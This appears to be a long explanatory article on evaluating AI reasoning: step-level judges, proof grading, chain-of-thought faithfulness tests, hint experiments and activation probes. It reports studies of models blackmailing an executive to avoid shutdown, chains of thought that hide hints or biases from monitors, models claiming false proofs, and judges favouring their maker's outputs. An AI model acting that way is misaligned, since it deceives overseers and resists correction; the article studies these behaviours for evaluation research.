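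Human labels still matter for newer judges. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that beat a standard process reward model by 9.2% on ProcessBench. But the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on much more step-level data, remained the best overall, and a model trained on automatically generated labels did very badly.

The scores of o1-mini and GPT-4o are weak evidence of how well today's best judges perform, because those judges are several generations newer. Even a perfect score on ProcessBench would be limited evidence that a judge can check current models' work. Its errors come from 2024 models, and a wrong step in a long proof by a current model may be much harder to find.

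### Scores from token probabilities

Some measures avoid both human labels and separate judges by using the probabilities that the model assigns as it writes. In *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026), the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over all the tokens in step *i*, give a distribution *p*ᵢ. The change from one step to the next is then

CSDᵢ = *D*(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ₊₁).

CSD stands for consecutive step divergence, and *D* measures how much two distributions, *p* and *q*, differ. One choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. A second measure compares each step with the last step. Freja and colleagues interpret small changes between steps as a sign of coherent reasoning and large ones as drift or contradiction.

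They computed these measures for open models with 7 billion parameters and trained classifiers to predict from the measures whether the final answer was right. On 500 competition problems, the best classifier reached an F1 (here in its more common sense, the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.88. They also report an AUC of 0.97, but this comes from AIME problems on which the model gave only 33 right answers, so the test set can have contained only a few right answers.

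The method was much weaker on medical exam questions, where the best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.63 to 0.70. The models answered 43% to 48% of these questions correctly, so a classifier that labeled every answer correct would score about 0.60 to 0.65.

Freja and colleagues compare their 0.88 favourably with scores of 62.6 to 79.6 out of 100 for earlier supervised judges, but the comparison doesn't show that their measure judges steps better. Their 0.88 is for predicting whether an answer is right. Locating the first wrong step is a different task, and Zheng and colleagues' process reward model scored the same 62.6 for it on MATH.

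Success at predicting right answers isn't evidence that a classifier measures validity either. A classifier that approves the faulty shrimp solution has correctly predicted that its answer, 45, is right. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions have right answers, and a perfect predictor of right answers would approve all 259. In the GSM8K part, it would approve only 7 of the 207 flawed solutions, so the problem would be easy to miss. A better test would use only solutions with right answers and check whether the measure separates the flawed ones from the sound ones.

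Another measure, which Lee and Hockenmaier describe, has the same weakness. It compares the probability of the right answer *a* with and without a piece of text *t*, given the question *q*:

log *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*) − log *g*′(*a* | *q*),

where *g* and *g*′ are models trained to predict the answer with and without the text. Suppose 45 has a probability of 0.2 given only the shrimp problem, and 0.8 once the text adds that peeling takes 30 minutes and sautéing 15. With logarithms to base 2, the text scores 2 bits. It makes 45 easy to predict because 30 + 15 = 45, even though both of its claims are false.

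Saparov and He made a similar inference. They compared several definitions of a correct proof and judged the most permissive one the most appropriate, partly because it agreed best with answer accuracy. But a permissive definition may agree with the answers because it accepts flawed proofs.

### Grading whole proofs

Many competition problems require a proof, so a grader has to assess the whole argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 reasoning models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. Two experienced olympiad competitors graded the proofs for each problem out of 7 points, for a maximum total of 42.

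The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score, 12.6, but it came out after the problems were public, so contamination might have raised its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available, scored 10.3. Seven of the 11 models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of those seven models' 168 proofs earned full marks.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Their most common failure was flawed logic, including unjustified steps. Some called a crucial step trivial, and others generalized a pattern from a few small cases without proving it. One model, QwQ, correctly deduced that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem but then gave just 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

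Models of this period performed about as well as top human contestants on AIME, which grades only final answers. Comparing those results with the USAMO results overstates the gap between how well models find answers and how well they write proofs, because USAMO problems are also harder. ProcessBench gives a cleaner comparison because it assesses the answer and the steps of the same solution.

The low scores on proofs did not last long. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an expanded version of MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, or about 41 of 42 points. A jury of language models graded the proofs, and the researchers then reviewed every one by hand. The two contests had different problems, and six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but these limitations could hardly explain a rise from 30% to 98%.

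Models still claim to have proofs they don't have in less familiar mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* also tests models on false versions of recent research claims and finds that they often claim to have proved the false versions. A model's score on true statements doesn't show how often this happens.

### Errors by the graders

Petrov and colleagues also tried using language models to grade the 2025 proofs. They gave each judge the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. The table shows average scores out of 42 for five of the models.

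| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

The model judges scored proofs too high, and o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times the score that human graders did. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct this, because o3-mini scored QwQ higher than R1, while human graders gave R1 ten times as many points as QwQ. The scores from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but relative to human grades, it gave 41.3% more points to proofs by OpenAI's models than to proofs by other companies' models.

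Clear writing may have swayed the judges. The judge o3-mini gave its highest marks to QwQ, which often writes simple solutions, and its lowest to Grok 3 and Gemini's Flash-Thinking, which tend to offer several solutions at once or present them chaotically. Petrov and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. A direct test would compare the judge's marks for a tidy and a messy version of the same flawed proof.

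Language models have become better judges since 2025, and *Beyond Benchmarks* cites evidence that they can now assess proofs quite reliably. But it also warns that substantial biases remain, so its researchers used a jury and checked the results themselves.

Human graders disagree too. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three experts grade each solution and, if they disagreed, brought in up to two more until three agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed only 47.8% of the time, though all had a reference solution. They left out about 30% of all solutions because the experts never reached agreement. The benchmark therefore lacks many of the cases people find hardest to judge, which may make automatic judges look better than they are.

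A reference solution can also mislead a grader when a problem can be solved correctly in several ways. In the shrimp problem, a solver could work batch by batch. Each batch of 30 takes 5 minutes to peel and 10 to sauté, so three batches take 3 × 15 = 45 minutes. This solution is valid, but a program that looked for the 30 minutes of sautéing would not find that figure in it. PrOntoQA avoids this difficulty because each of its problems has only one proof.

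Graders must also decide how much a solution may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier found no consensus on this. For example, one set of annotators considered the step "A part of something is present in that something" necessary, and another did not. The right standard probably depends on the reader. A mathematician may accept a gap that a student couldn't fill, but olympiad graders were right to penalise models that skipped the hardest part of a proof.

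Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because they often make a mistake and then correct it. If a model writes that peeling takes 30 minutes and then changes it to 15, the solution still has a wrong first step under ProcessBench's rule. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing measures were not designed for such text. Grading only the steps that the final answer depends on may be fairer, but the grader then has to work out which steps those are.

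### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of these judgements. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and software checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Tidy prose doesn't affect the result, any valid route is accepted, and the software rejects any gap it can't fill. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible, including simpler ones such as redoing the arithmetic, and treat grading against a rubric as weaker evidence.

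The software can't check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In the shrimp problem, the cook peels everything before sautéing. If a translation let her peel the next batch while the previous one cooked, the first batch would be ready to cook after 5 minutes and the three batches would then take 30 minutes, for a total of 35. Lean could accept a valid proof that the answer is 35, so a person still has to compare the two statements.

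Writing formal proofs is also harder for models than writing ordinary ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that models could not yet use Lean reliably on difficult research-level problems, and some systems built for formal proof cost more than $50 per problem. A minor error can also make Lean reject an otherwise sound proof, as Petrov and colleagues point out, so a failure may show only that the model writes Lean badly. If Lean accepts a proof, that is very strong evidence that the proof is valid.

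### How the model found the proof

A valid proof establishes its result no matter how the model found it. A model could get 45 by halving the number of shrimp, then write out the peeling and sautéing times correctly because solutions to such problems usually look like that. Every grader should give the solution full marks, and Lean would accept a formal version.

Mathematicians also publish proofs that leave out false starts and don't follow the order of discovery. In the USAMO study, Petrov and colleagues removed the models' chains of thought and gave graders only the finished proofs. The scores show how well the models can write a proof, which is difficult in itself, but not what computation led to it.

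An invalid step is equally ambiguous. The model that put peeling at 30 minutes and sautéing at 15 may have guessed both numbers to fit a total it already had, or it may have worked out both times correctly and attached them to the wrong stages. The text is the same in either case, so testing faithfulness requires changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes too.

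## Testing whether the written steps produce the answer

Suppose someone gives a model the shrimp problem and adds that a chef thinks the answer is 45. The model writes that peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing takes 30, adds them up and answers 45, without mentioning the chef. Every step is valid, but the steps don't show whether the model got 45 by adding the two times or took it from the chef and wrote steps to match.

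Researchers can test whether writing the steps makes the model more accurate. They can also test whether the answer depends on what the steps say, so that a different peeling time would lead to a different total. Finally, they can test whether the steps mention everything that influenced the answer, including the chef.

A model could do better with the text only because the extra tokens give it room for computation that the words don't describe. It could also add the 15 and the 30 as written, but skip its usual check because the total agrees with the chef's. The steps would then produce the answer, but the text would be incomplete because it leaves out the skipped check. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning tokens in general are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of it.

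The easiest test of whether the written steps help is to compare a model's accuracy with and without them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which Sprague and colleagues found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. The gain was often negligible on tests of general knowledge, and writing out steps made models do worse on some tasks where deliberation also makes people do worse. In other studies covered by the survey, models could still reach right answers when the worked examples in the prompt contained invalid steps, as long as the examples were coherent. So better accuracy doesn't show that a model follows the meaning of the steps.

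### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing

Researchers test whether the answer depends on the written steps by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that most later work builds on. It used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and an Anthropic assistant model with 175 billion parameters. The model long predates reasoning models and wrote only about four sentences per question.

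The simplest change is to cut the text short. Lanham and colleagues cut it off after each sentence, asked the model for an answer immediately, and checked whether it matched the answer after the full text. They summarised the results as an area over the curve (AOC), which is roughly the share of answers that differ from the final one, averaged over the cutting points. An AOC of 0 would mean the text never changed the answer.

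They also inserted errors. Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. The altered sentence put the second figure at 20%. The model duly worked out 6%, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, though the right answer was slightly closer.)

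The table shows accuracy in per cent and both AOC values for five of the tests.

| Test | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | AOC, text cut short | AOC, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
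| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written steps changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on ARC Easy. On LogiQA they changed many answers but hardly improved the score, and on HellaSwag they lowered the score, so answers can depend on the written steps without becoming more accurate.

On all eight tests, inserting an error changed more answers than cutting the text did. Some of that difference may not be due to the error, because the model writes a new continuation after the altered sentence, and this can lead to a different answer even without an error. Regenerating the text after an unaltered sentence would show how often this happens.

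The paraphrasing test looked for information that the model could use but a reader couldn't see, encoded in the exact wording or punctuation of the steps. A second model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the first model continued from the reworded version. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every benchmark, so hidden information probably wasn't the source of the gains from writing out steps.

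Finally, Lanham and colleagues replaced all the written steps with strings of dots. If the model needed only the extra computation that comes with extra tokens, the dots should have helped too. They didn't, and on some tests accuracy fell slightly. But the model may never have seen such strings in training, so the result leaves open whether a model could learn to use them.

Reliance on the text also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely to change its answer after writing out the steps than the one with 175 billion. The researchers also used addition problems, so that they could control the difficulty. On these, larger models relied on the text less, and all the models relied on it less for easier sums.

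Lanham and colleagues interpret this as larger models being less faithful, which goes a bit further than the evidence. Suppose a large model works out 15 and 30 internally, adds them, and then writes down those steps. Removing the text won't change its answer, even though the text describes the computation correctly. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to see the model's internal process. Their tests measure whether the model uses the text, which is only indirect evidence of whether the text is accurate.

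### An error in the shrimp problem

Inserting an error is most informative when each way the model could handle it leads to a different answer. Suppose a researcher changes the first line of the shrimp solution to say that peeling takes 20 minutes, then lets the model continue.

| What the model does next | Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 and 30 | 50 | It uses the written peeling time |
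| Points out the mistake and goes back to 15 | 45 | It compares the line with the problem |
| Carries on without comment | 45 | It ignores the line, or corrects it silently |
| Reads the problem in a new way | 35, for instance | The error has disrupted its work |

An answer of 50 is the clearest result, while 45 is harder to interpret. Nwadike and colleagues want a change in a step to change the answer, but a model that catches the planted error and still answers 45 fails this test because it checked the step. A score like the AOC groups that model with one that ignored the step. Only the continuation can distinguish them, and even that may not be enough if the model doesn't mention the error.

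Newer models give all of these responses. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of solutions to GSM8K problems and had them finish the solutions. They tested each kind of change to the beginning on 100 problems. On average, the models solved 96.4% of the problems when the beginning was correct and 78.4% when it contained an arithmetic error.

The small models' scores fell the most. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 73%, and GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one percentage point higher with the error than without it.

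In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more, and then gives away half. The altered solution listed his total as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. On a different problem, Gemini 3 Flash labeled the planted figure a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large replaced the same figure with the right one without identifying which figure had been wrong.

Other changes had less effect. Accuracy fell by about 2 points when the researchers left out steps and by less than half a point when they added irrelevant ones. Changing the units partway through lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, though many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered it by about 3 points, but not always because the model used the equation. When Ministral 8B was told that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4, it reinterpreted the whole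 problem instead of using the equation and answered 60 squats, when the right answer was 45. A wrong answer after a planted error therefore shows that the model followed the error only if the answer is the one the error leads to.

These results are weaker evidence about a model's own chain of thought, because the opening lines came from the dataset's solutions, and a model might rely on another writer's work more or less than on its own. The significance marks in the study's tables are also puzzling, because they flag a 7-point drop for Gemma 3 4B but not a 35-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B, which is far too large to be due to chance on 100 problems.

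### Starting again from one sentence

Deleting a sentence from a finished solution can understate how much it matters, because later steps may repeat its result. For example, if researchers delete the line giving a peeling time of 15 minutes but leave "15 + 30 = 45" further down, the model can still read the 15 there. Cutting everything after the deleted line as well and requiring an immediate answer can overstate how much the line matters, because the model has no chance to work out the peeling time later.

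Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid both problems by letting the model write the rest of the solution again:

1. Keep the text before the chosen sentence, *S*.
2. With *S* in place, let the model finish the solution 100 times, and record the answers.
3. Remove *S* and let the model finish another 100 times from the same point. It now writes a new sentence, *T*, where *S* was. Keep only the runs in which *T* differs clearly in meaning from *S*.
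4. Compare the two sets of answers.

The measure of importance is

*D*(*p*(answer without *S*) ‖ *p*(answer with *S*)),

where *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, suppose the model answers 45 in 90% of the runs with the sentence and 50% of the runs without it, and gives a single wrong answer in the rest. With natural logarithms, the importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

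Bogdan and colleagues applied this mainly to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They chose ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model started toward an answer of 20. That is one too many, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits. In its 13th sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually gave 419,430, a number with 19 binary digits.

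Resampling showed that the chance of a right answer rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer misses this rise because the model has made a plan but hasn't yet carried it out. The same pattern held across the ten problems. Calculations seemed to matter most when the researchers forced immediate answers, but sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more when they let the model continue, presumably because the calculations would have followed from the plan anyway.

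Resampling can miss a step that the answer needs. If it removes the line about peeling, the model may start with the sautéing and work out the peeling afterwards. The answer is 45 either way, so the line gets an importance near zero even though the sum depends on the 15. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes an idea each time it comes back and counts the removals needed before it stops returning. The paper measures the idea's importance using only runs in which it never reappears. However, those runs may be unusual in other ways. A solution to the shrimp problem that never mentions a peeling time probably contains other mistakes too.

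Researchers used this method to test whether the reasons that models write down affect what they do. Four open reasoning models played a company's AI assistant that learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, the models wrote that their survival came first and then blackmailed the executive. The sentences about survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Their importance scores were between 0.001 and 0.003, where a shift from 50% to 53% between two possible outcomes would score about 0.002. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

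This result shows that a reason in a chain of thought may have little effect on the decision that follows it. Macar and colleagues don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation played a part, since something inside the model could affect the decision without appearing in the text.

Their results also raise a doubt about tests that insert errors. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A model may ignore a line that doesn't fit what it was writing, and the test would then understate how much the model relies on its own text.

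This doubt seems less serious in mathematics. When Macar and colleagues repeated the comparison on competition problems, the model continued as if the sentence weren't there for 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of those it had written itself.

### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers use hints like the chef's remark in the shrimp problem to test whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer. They add a hint to the question, measure how much it changes the answers, and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, point out that this is useful because researchers know about the hint they added, even though the model's true reasoning may be extremely complex and hard to establish.

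Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments of this kind in 2023. They put biased worked examples in the prompt, and models gave answers that fitted the bias but never mentioned it in their explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, reports similar omissions by reasoning models.

How often models acknowledge using a hint depends on the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the three reasoning models tested by Chua and Evans acknowledged hints much more often than ordinary models did, though the only type of hint tested was an opinion about the answer. It also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a helpful hint agrees with what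 the model works out anyway, which leaves little to report, while a harmful hint creates a conflict that the model has to resolve.

These rates need some care, because a model may give the hinted answer without having used the hint. Let *X* be that answer. The effect of the hint is

*p*(*X* with the hint) − *p*(*X* without the hint).

If a hint raises the probability of *X* from 20% to 50%, then about 40% of the *X* answers given with the hint would probably have occurred without it. A model that acknowledged the hint only when it made a difference would mention it in the other 60%, and would look dishonest in the 40% where it didn't mention the hint.

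Models also write unfaithful text when answering naturally worded questions with no planted hint, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. Some models had systematic biases that their text never mentioned, and some used clearly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models did this less than others, but they still did it.

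Macar and colleagues give good reasons to think that a model's written steps can help produce its answer even when the steps don't mention a hint the model was given. They gave the distilled 14-billion-parameter R1 multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the remark raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the first part of each response into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times.

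Even with the hint gone, the model still tended towards the hinted answer, and the tendency usually grew gradually as Macar and colleagues moved more of the written steps. The steps must therefore have carried the hint's influence. They call this nudged reasoning. The hint affects which facts the model brings up and whether it reconsiders, and these small effects add up. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often with a hint. More than 80% of the time, hints also don't change the answer, which would be odd if models simply adopted them.

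The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks. A response that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would presumably show a similar rise when moved sentence by sentence, because any text that argues for B makes B more likely. Comparing the two responses would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. But the experiment does show that the written steps can produce the answer even when they omit the hint.

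In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate whose résumé stayed the same while the name was changed to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models virtually never mention such characteristics in their reasoning. Yet across eight résumés, differences in which considerations the model wrote down, such as whether the candidate was overqualified, accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight. Checking the reasoning for false statements might therefore miss this bias.

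Some researchers separate faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the written steps to detect a problem. *Lie to Me* describes work showing that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because it omits an important factor.

### Useful text with the wrong meaning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chain of thought improves accuracy because its steps mean what they appear to mean. They trained small models from scratch, which let them control what the text meant. Each model had 500 million parameters and learned to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

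The written steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell *n* that it considers, A\* computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the number of moves taken to reach the cell and *h* is an estimate of how many remain. Here the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A cell that took 5 moves to reach and is 7 columns and 4 rows from the goal has *f* = 5 + 11 = 16. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest *f* next. The training text recorded each cell it considered and each one it finished with, followed by the path. Software could therefore check every step a model wrote, much as it can with moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

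Models trained on these traces found paths much more reliably than models trained only on the finished paths. But they often wrote an invalid trace and still gave a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other models with each maze paired with a trace from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and often better on types of maze not seen in training. Reinforcement learning made paths more accurate without consistently making the traces more valid. The length of a trace was only weakly related to how hard the maze was, which counts against treating length as a sign of effort.

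So intermediate text can help even when its apparent meaning has nothing to do with the problem. The experiment doesn't establish how it helps. The model might use the tokens it writes to carry out some other computation, or training on traces might have taught it something about mazes that it would retain without writing a trace. Lanham and colleagues' dots didn't help, but their model hadn't been trained with dots, whereas the maze models were trained on the same kind of trace they later produced.

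The chains of thought of large models can be meaningful even though the maze model's were not. Training only on mazes gives a model nothing that connects a word with its ordinary meaning. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text in which "peeling takes 20 minutes" usually comes before sums that use 20. When GPT-4o-mini halved a planted 54 and answered 27, it was using the written number for its meaning. The maze experiment shows that better accuracy isn't enough to infer that a model uses the meaning of its written steps, and that researchers have to test this for each model and task.

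### Answers with little or no text

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may not need the steps it does write. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models distilled from R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used 250 grade-school problems from GSM8K in 11 languages, and translated AIME problems. Like Lanham and colleagues, they cut each chain of thought at various points and prompted the model to answer.

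With no written steps, the 32-billion-parameter model got about 20% of the grade-school problems right on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. Its accuracy rose steadily as it was given more of the steps it had written.

An early right answer is less impressive if the visible text already states it. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues defined a latent reasoning score,

LRS = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*)(1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*.

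Here *r* is the share of the text that the model sees, *a*(*r*) is its accuracy when it sees that share, and *g*(*r*) is the share of its right answers that already appear in the visible text. If *a*(*r*) were 60% and *g*(*r*) were 25% at every *r*, the score would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on the English grade-school problems and 0.30 on the Swahili ones. It scored 0.06 on AIME in English. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely on the text more for harder sums.

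A model with a high score may still have needed its text. If the visible part of the shrimp solution includes the 15 minutes for peeling and the 30 for sautéing, the model only has to add them, but this counts as latent reasoning because the answer, 45, hasn't appeared yet. The results with no text at all are more informative. The largest model's first attempt was wrong on four out of five grade-school problems, which doesn't support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the chain of thought mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed.

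A low score can also be misleading. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model built from the same base model as the distilled model, scored only 0.11 on the English problems, and it was more accurate than the distilled model on shortened texts. It often wrote the right answer in the first fifth of its text and kept writing. Cutting the last four-fifths therefore has little effect on its answers, but the opening steps may still have produced them.

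A model that answers correctly without written steps could also be recalling the answer from memory. To check this, Liu and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly without written steps at least once in ten attempts, and reworded them without changing the answers. The 32-billion-parameter model then solved 81% of the reworded English questions without written steps and 99% with them. Some failures without written steps would be expected even if the rewording had no effect, because a model that solved a question once in ten attempts may fail all of the next ten.

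They also changed one number in each question to make the old answer wrong, and counted how often the model still gave it. The same model repeated the old answer on 32% of the English questions when it answered without writing any text, and on 20% when it could write. These figures overstate recall, because about 10% of the edits did not change the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute the answer, but this test can't show that. If the number of shrimps rises from 90 to 120, a model that answers 70 passes because it hasn't repeated the old answer of 45, even though the right answer is now 60. To show that the models recompute, researchers would at least have to count how often they give the new right answer.

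## Reading intermediate results from activations

If a model works out both stages of the shrimp problem without writing any steps, its activations should contain the 15 and the 30 before it prints 45. But the numbers in an activation have no labels, so researchers need a way to tell whether a particular result is there.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from an activation. To look for the sautéing time, a researcher would run the model on thousands of versions of the problem. For each one, she would save the activation at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the question, together with the correct sautéing time. If **h** is the activation, the probe computes

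**p** = softmax(**Wh** + **c**).

The matrix **W** has one row of weights for each possible time, so **Wh** + **c** gives a score for each one. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the only options were 30 minutes with a score of 2 and 40 minutes with a score of 1, the probabilities would be 73% and 27%, and the probe would predict 30 minutes.

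Training adjusts **W** and **c** to make the correct times more probable, but leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on problems not used in training. Repeating both steps for every layer shows where in the model the sautéing time becomes readable.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading, because the activation also carries information about the question. In the original problem, sautéing takes 30 minutes, which is also the batch size stated in the question, so a probe that predicts 30 may be decoding only the batch size. With 120 shrimps, the batch size is still 30 but sautéing takes 40 minutes, so a probe that decodes only the batch size would get the time wrong.

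If only the number of shrimps changes, the sautéing time in minutes is always a third of that number, so a probe could predict every time correctly from the number of shrimps alone. The researcher therefore has to vary the batch size as well. At 10 minutes a batch, 120 shrimps take 40 minutes in batches of 30 but 30 minutes in batches of 40, and a probe that used only the number of shrimps would get at least one of these times wrong.

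### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with several layers could also take the number of shrimps, the batch size and the minutes per batch from the activation and calculate the sautéing time itself, even if the model never did. Or it could memorise which label goes with which input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

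They studied grammar, where a probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, such a probe could score well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the data to match, so that "walk" might count as an adjective every time it appears. Those labels have nothing to do with grammar, and the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then define

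selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy.

For the shrimp problem, a control task could assign a random time to each number of shrimps, such as 70 minutes to every problem with 90 shrimps. Suppose a linear probe gets 90% of the real sautéing times right and 35% of the random ones, a selectivity of 55 percentage points. If a larger probe gets 96% and 88%, its selectivity is only 8 points. The larger probe is more accurate but provides weaker evidence, because it can get almost as many random times right by memorising them. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy.

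In the shrimp problem, a linear probe could be highly selective without detecting a sautéing time in the activations. It could detect only the number of shrimps and learn to divide it by three, yet fail on the random labels because they follow no rule. High selectivity would therefore not be enough to show that the activations encode the sautéing time, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that activations encode the property in question. Varied problems are needed to expose a probe that relies on a number in the question, since control tasks can only expose one that memorises.

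Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. This method got 94.28% of the real parts of speech right and 74.48% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 19.80 points, although other tests in the paper suggested that the prompt learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. A control label depends only on the word, and an activation usually reveals which word it came from, so the control score can also reflect information already in the activation.

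Researchers can also design a control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from the chains of thought of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a run without a chain of thought would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone doesn't explain their performance.

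### Decoding with the model's own vocabulary

A probe needs labelled examples and finds only what the researcher trained it to find. Other methods use the model itself to turn an activation into words. At the last layer, a language model multiplies its activation by an unembedding matrix, *W*ᵤ, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a blogger called nostalgebraist, applies the same matrix to the activation **h** at an earlier layer:

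softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(**h**)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. If 15 and 30 ranked highly in the middle layers of a model solving the shrimp problem, and 45 only near the end, this would suggest that it worked out the stages before the total. But the method assumes that earlier layers represent words in the same way as the last one, and in early layers it often produces nonsense.

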